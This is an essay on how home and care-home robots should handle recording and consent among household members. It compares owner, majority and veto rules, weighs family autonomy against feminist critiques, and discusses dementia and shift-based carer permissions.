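| Decision rule | What the robot does | What the rule gets wrong |
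|---|---|---|
| The owner decides | Records everyone | Treats buying a machine as authority over other people |
| The majority decides | Records everyone, by two votes to one | Lets a polite guest decide what happens to the wife |
| The person observed has a veto | Records only when the wife is out of view | Can stop a parent from checking on a child |
| The most protective wish wins | Doesn't record at all | Lets one person block a recording that doesn't show them |

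Letting the owner decide is easy to program, but the result would reverse if the wife had paid for the robot, even though nobody's reasons had changed. The owner may also not live in the home. Participants in *Strangers in the Room* (2020) worried about the powers landlords could have as administrators of smart devices.

A majority vote can't settle a disagreement between two people, although it sounds fairer. In this home, the result depends on whether the sister has a vote and who hears her answer. According to *AI For Privacy in Smart Homes* (2025), people who share a home with a device's owner, or work there, often defer to the owner. If the sister told the robot privately that she objected, the vote would be two to one against recording. A vote also doesn't account for how much each person cares, so two mild preferences can outweigh one strong objection.

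A veto lets the wife refuse to be filmed while still letting her husband film himself. But some people have bad reasons for refusing, or are too young to judge the danger. A man who hits his wife could veto the recording that would prove it. A six-year-old who has swallowed tablets could tell the robot to leave the bathroom, and his father could not then use it to check on him.

If the most protective wish always wins, the wife can stop the robot from recording even when only her husband and son are in the room. That may be reasonable if she is protecting her son, but the same rule can override the person it is supposed to help. A grandmother may want a camera in her bedroom in case she falls. If her son thinks it undignified, he can block it, although she is the one who would be recorded and who might lie on the floor all night after a fall.

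When adults disagree about optional recording, the best starting point seems to be letting the person who would be recorded veto it. This leaves the decision to the person whose privacy is at stake, regardless of who paid for the robot. The developer would still need exceptions for emergencies and young children.

Before applying any decision rule, the robot should ask what the recording is for. The husband wants to know if his son falls. The robot could watch for falls and call a parent without saving any video, which might satisfy both parents. If the wife objects to being watched at all, the conflict remains. The robot would also have to handle the couple's separate answers discreetly. This may be difficult for current models, since they did worse in LUDIUS when they had to work out what someone else knew.

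### When may a parent overrule a child?

Parents have authority over young children that spouses don't have over each other. For example, they don't need a baby's permission to check on it while it sleeps. But devices can extend this authority without anyone deciding they should. *On the Principle of Accountability* (2020) cites research in which parents could see from a smart lock's records when their children came home. A family might buy such a lock to keep out burglars and end up using it to enforce a curfew.

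Children's objections to being monitored tend to grow as they get older, as the Chinese poll of schoolchildren suggested, but there is no single age at which those objections should start to count in every family. *You Can't Just Automate It* (2026), a study of Taiwanese families, notes that researchers know less about how relations between parents and children affect smart-home arrangements outside the West.

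A robot can respect a parent's responsibility without giving the parent unlimited access. If a 15-year-old hasn't come down to breakfast, her father could send the robot to knock and ask whether she is all right. If she answers, it could report only that she answered. If she doesn't, her father could go in himself, or send the robot if he is away. Saving video of her room, or letting him secretly watch it every evening, would go far beyond checking that she is safe.

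This approach assumes that the parent isn't a danger to the child. A teenager whose father beats her may need to tell someone outside the family, and a robot that reports all her conversations to him could stop her. A parent's authority to check on a child is therefore a poor reason to let the parent read everything the child says to the robot.

### Should a family be free to set all its own rules?

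People who distrust fixed rules can argue that families and communities should run their own homes, because relatives know each other's habits and have to live with the consequences. Outsiders can also mistake an unfamiliar way of life for a harmful one. Governments in Australia and Canada removed many Indigenous children from their families, partly because officials regarded Indigenous family life as inferior. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), the political theorist Chandran Kukathas defended wide toleration for communities, including illiberal ones, as long as their members are free to leave.

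Feminist critics reply that leaving the home alone protects whoever already has power there. The legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon argued in *Toward a Feminist Theory of the State* (1989) that legal privacy had shielded men who beat and raped women at home. The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued in *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989) that the state can't stay out of family life, because its laws on marriage, divorce and property already shape families. In a later essay, *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, she warned that special rights for cultural groups could strengthen men's control over women at home.

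Okin's point applies closely to robots, because a developer that gives one person the password and calls the result "the family's choice" has intervened on that person's side. The freedom to leave also offers the least protection to the people who most need it, such as a woman with no income or a migrant worker whose employer controls her residence permit.

The best reply from the other side is that a fixed rule gives part of the husband's power over the decision to a company. His wife can't argue with the company, and its staff may know nothing about her religion. She may also agree with the custom that the company wants to protect her from. Not all feminists reject domestic privacy, either. In *Uneasy Access* (1988), the philosopher Anita Allen argued that women need privacy of their own, and that many had been confined to the home with little privacy there.

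The evidence from Jordan supports the feminist side on surveillance. *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* compares 30 interviews from 2022 with 28 from 2025, after the country adopted a data-protection law. In 2022, employers mostly justified cameras as a safety measure. By 2025, some said they had a right to use cameras because the law didn't forbid it. "There's a law, but no one checks," a labour-law expert said. The researchers conclude that families used an unclear law to justify monitoring that the law might have limited.

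The interviews can't show that the law caused this change, because only 16 people took part in both rounds and cameras had become more common in the meantime. The interviews do show that a legal right may not help someone who is afraid to use it. By contrast, a fixed rule built into a robot works without a complaint or an inspector.

Fixed rules are easiest to justify when a mistake would do serious harm and the person affected can't safely refuse. Those conditions apply to secret filming, but not to who sleeps beside whom or whether guests may see the kitchen, so a developer has no good reason to overrule a family on those two questions.

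### Candidate fixed rules

Even a rule that protects the weakest person in a home can be based on one particular kind of home. The table shows whether each of five candidate rules has this bias.

| Candidate rule | Possible cultural bias | A better version |
|---|---|---|
| Never secretly record anyone undressed | The developer may mean naked, while the person filmed means bareheaded | Include anything the person has told the robot she keeps covered |
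| Announce when someone elsewhere can see through the camera | A guest or worker may not understand the language | Add a standard light and sound |
| Stay out of a live-in worker's room unless she invites the robot in | She may sleep in the children's room or the kitchen | Protect the place where she sleeps and changes, at the times she uses it |
| Let every adult see who has access to the robot | Some families expect one elder to manage such things | Keep the rule, but don't alert anyone when a person checks the list |
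| Let teenagers close their bedrooms to the robot | Many teenagers share a room, and families disagree about when independence begins | Make it a default that the family can change |

The ban on secretly recording undressed people is the strongest candidate for a shared standard. Families who use the sauna naked together and families who cover their hair at home could both accept it, because neither custom involves secret recording. The harm is also well known to police in England and Wales, where NCVPP's *Violence Against Women & Girls and Public Protection Strategic Threat Risk Assessment* (2026) lists image-based abuse among its five most critical threats.

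A ban on secretly recording undressed people still leaves open whether a woman with uncovered hair counts as undressed. She can tell the robot to treat her hair as private, but that reveals something about her religion, and a guest may never get the chance to tell it. Banning all secret recording would avoid the problem, but it would also stop a woman from using the robot to collect evidence of her husband's violence. The narrower ban is therefore a better fixed rule, and the wider one is a better default.

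Letting every adult see who has access is deliberately biased against households where one person controls everything, because the rule exists to limit that control. The elder stays in charge of the robot but can't secretly give a cousin access to the camera. By contrast, the rule about teenagers' bedrooms would impose one view of growing up on families whose children may be safe and content with another.

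### Coggins's objections to robots that follow norms

Household rules spare the company from deciding what is normal, but they may not avoid most of these problems. Coggins gives reasons in a thesis chapter listing seven "troubles" with robots that comply with social norms. The general argument is that people learn from a norm what others expect of them, but this doesn't make the norm good.

Household rules deal best with *norm bias*, in which a robot follows one group's customs and offends another group. Coggins imagines a receptionist robot in western Europe that asks visitors to uncover their faces, insulting women who wear a hijab. A hijab normally leaves the face uncovered, so the example better fits a niqab, or face veil. The slip shows how easily someone trying to avoid cultural bias can get a custom wrong. A family that states its own rules is less likely to get its own customs wrong,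 although a couple from different backgrounds may still disagree.

*Paternalism* means deciding for other people what is good for them. Coggins worries about experts who choose the norms for everyone. If households set the rules instead, a husband can still act paternalistically, for example by having the robot report where his wife goes "for her own safety". The objection to paternalism therefore also applies to household rules whenever one adult sets them for another.

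The *tyranny of the majority* may be worse at home than in a country, where voters can form new alliances. A daughter-in-law who lives with her husband and his parents could lose every vote by three to one for years. Fixed rules would protect her from the worst results, and a veto over recordings of herself would protect her from many others.

People can also follow a norm that most of them privately dislike, because each thinks the others support it. Social scientists call this *pluralistic ignorance*. Coggins cites a study of American students who disliked heavy drinking but thought their classmates approved of it. Four flatmates might each tolerate a camera in the kitchen because they assume the other three want it. If the robot asked each of them privately, it could find that nobody does. It could then announce the result without saying who gave which answer. This works with four people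 but not with a couple, because each partner would know what the other had said.

The remaining three troubles concern change, and all of them apply to household rules:

- **Paths of least resistance.** People keep habits that conflict with their own values. Parents may believe that their son and daughter deserve equal privacy but knock only on his door, and a robot that learned by watching would copy them.
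- **Outdated norms.** A rule that suited a nine-year-old may humiliate her at 14 if nobody remembers to change it.
- **Norms that the robot changes.** A family may stop knocking because the robot always announces who is coming, and then find that they walk in on each other when it is switched off.

A robot can still take into account what families tell it. Coggins doesn't want researchers to abandon robots that follow norms, but recommends including marginalised people in designing them. For a home robot, that means asking the daughter-in-law as well as her husband, and asking again later.

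### When consent expires

A person's consent can become out of date even if the household never changes its settings. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* that relatives often set up and repair the devices that older people use at home. The person receiving care may therefore have little control over them from the first day. Some people in *Strangers in the Room* thought the advantages of monitoring outweighed concerns about their relatives' autonomy, but the relatives might have disagreed.

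Dementia makes it harder to know whose wishes to follow. Suppose a man in the early stages agrees to a bathroom camera that detects falls. Two years later, he no longer remembers agreeing and shouts whenever he notices the camera. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that the wishes a person expressed while competent should generally govern their later care, which favours keeping the camera. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objected that this can sacrifice the interests of the person who exists now, and her view gives more weight to the man's distress.

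His earlier agreement is a good reason to consider the camera, but the robot shouldn't treat it as final or ignore his shouting. When he objects, the robot could stop filming, switch to a less revealing sensor, and ask whoever makes decisions on his behalf to review the arrangement. If only the camera can detect his falls, someone has to weigh his distress against the risk that he will lie injured on the floor.

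A woman who refused all cameras while she was well may later seem untroubled by one. She may have changed her mind, or she may no longer understand what the camera does. A robot can't tell which from her behaviour alone, so it should not treat her lack of protest as permission.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend making a robot's adjustments reversible, with clear controls to pause, review or reset them. They also suggest blurring views when detail isn't needed and storing summaries instead of raw recordings. These controls help only if the person can use them, so someone with severe dementia needs another person to review the settings regularly. That reviewer should not always be the relative who installed the robot, who may find it hard to admit that the robot is causing distress.

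In care homes, staff change from shift to shift. A resident may let the robot show her regular carer when she needs help in the bathroom, but not a male replacement. If the robot has recorded her permission under "carer", he will get the same access. The robot should record permission for intimate matters under a carer's name and end that carer's access when the shift ends.

Carers need to agree to recording too. A morning carer may accept it because it could protect her from a false accusation, while the evening carer objects. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues note that clinicians may want detailed data when residents want strict limits. A care home therefore can't assume that one signed form covers everyone in the room. At each change of shift, the robot could stop optional recording until the new carer and the resident both agree.
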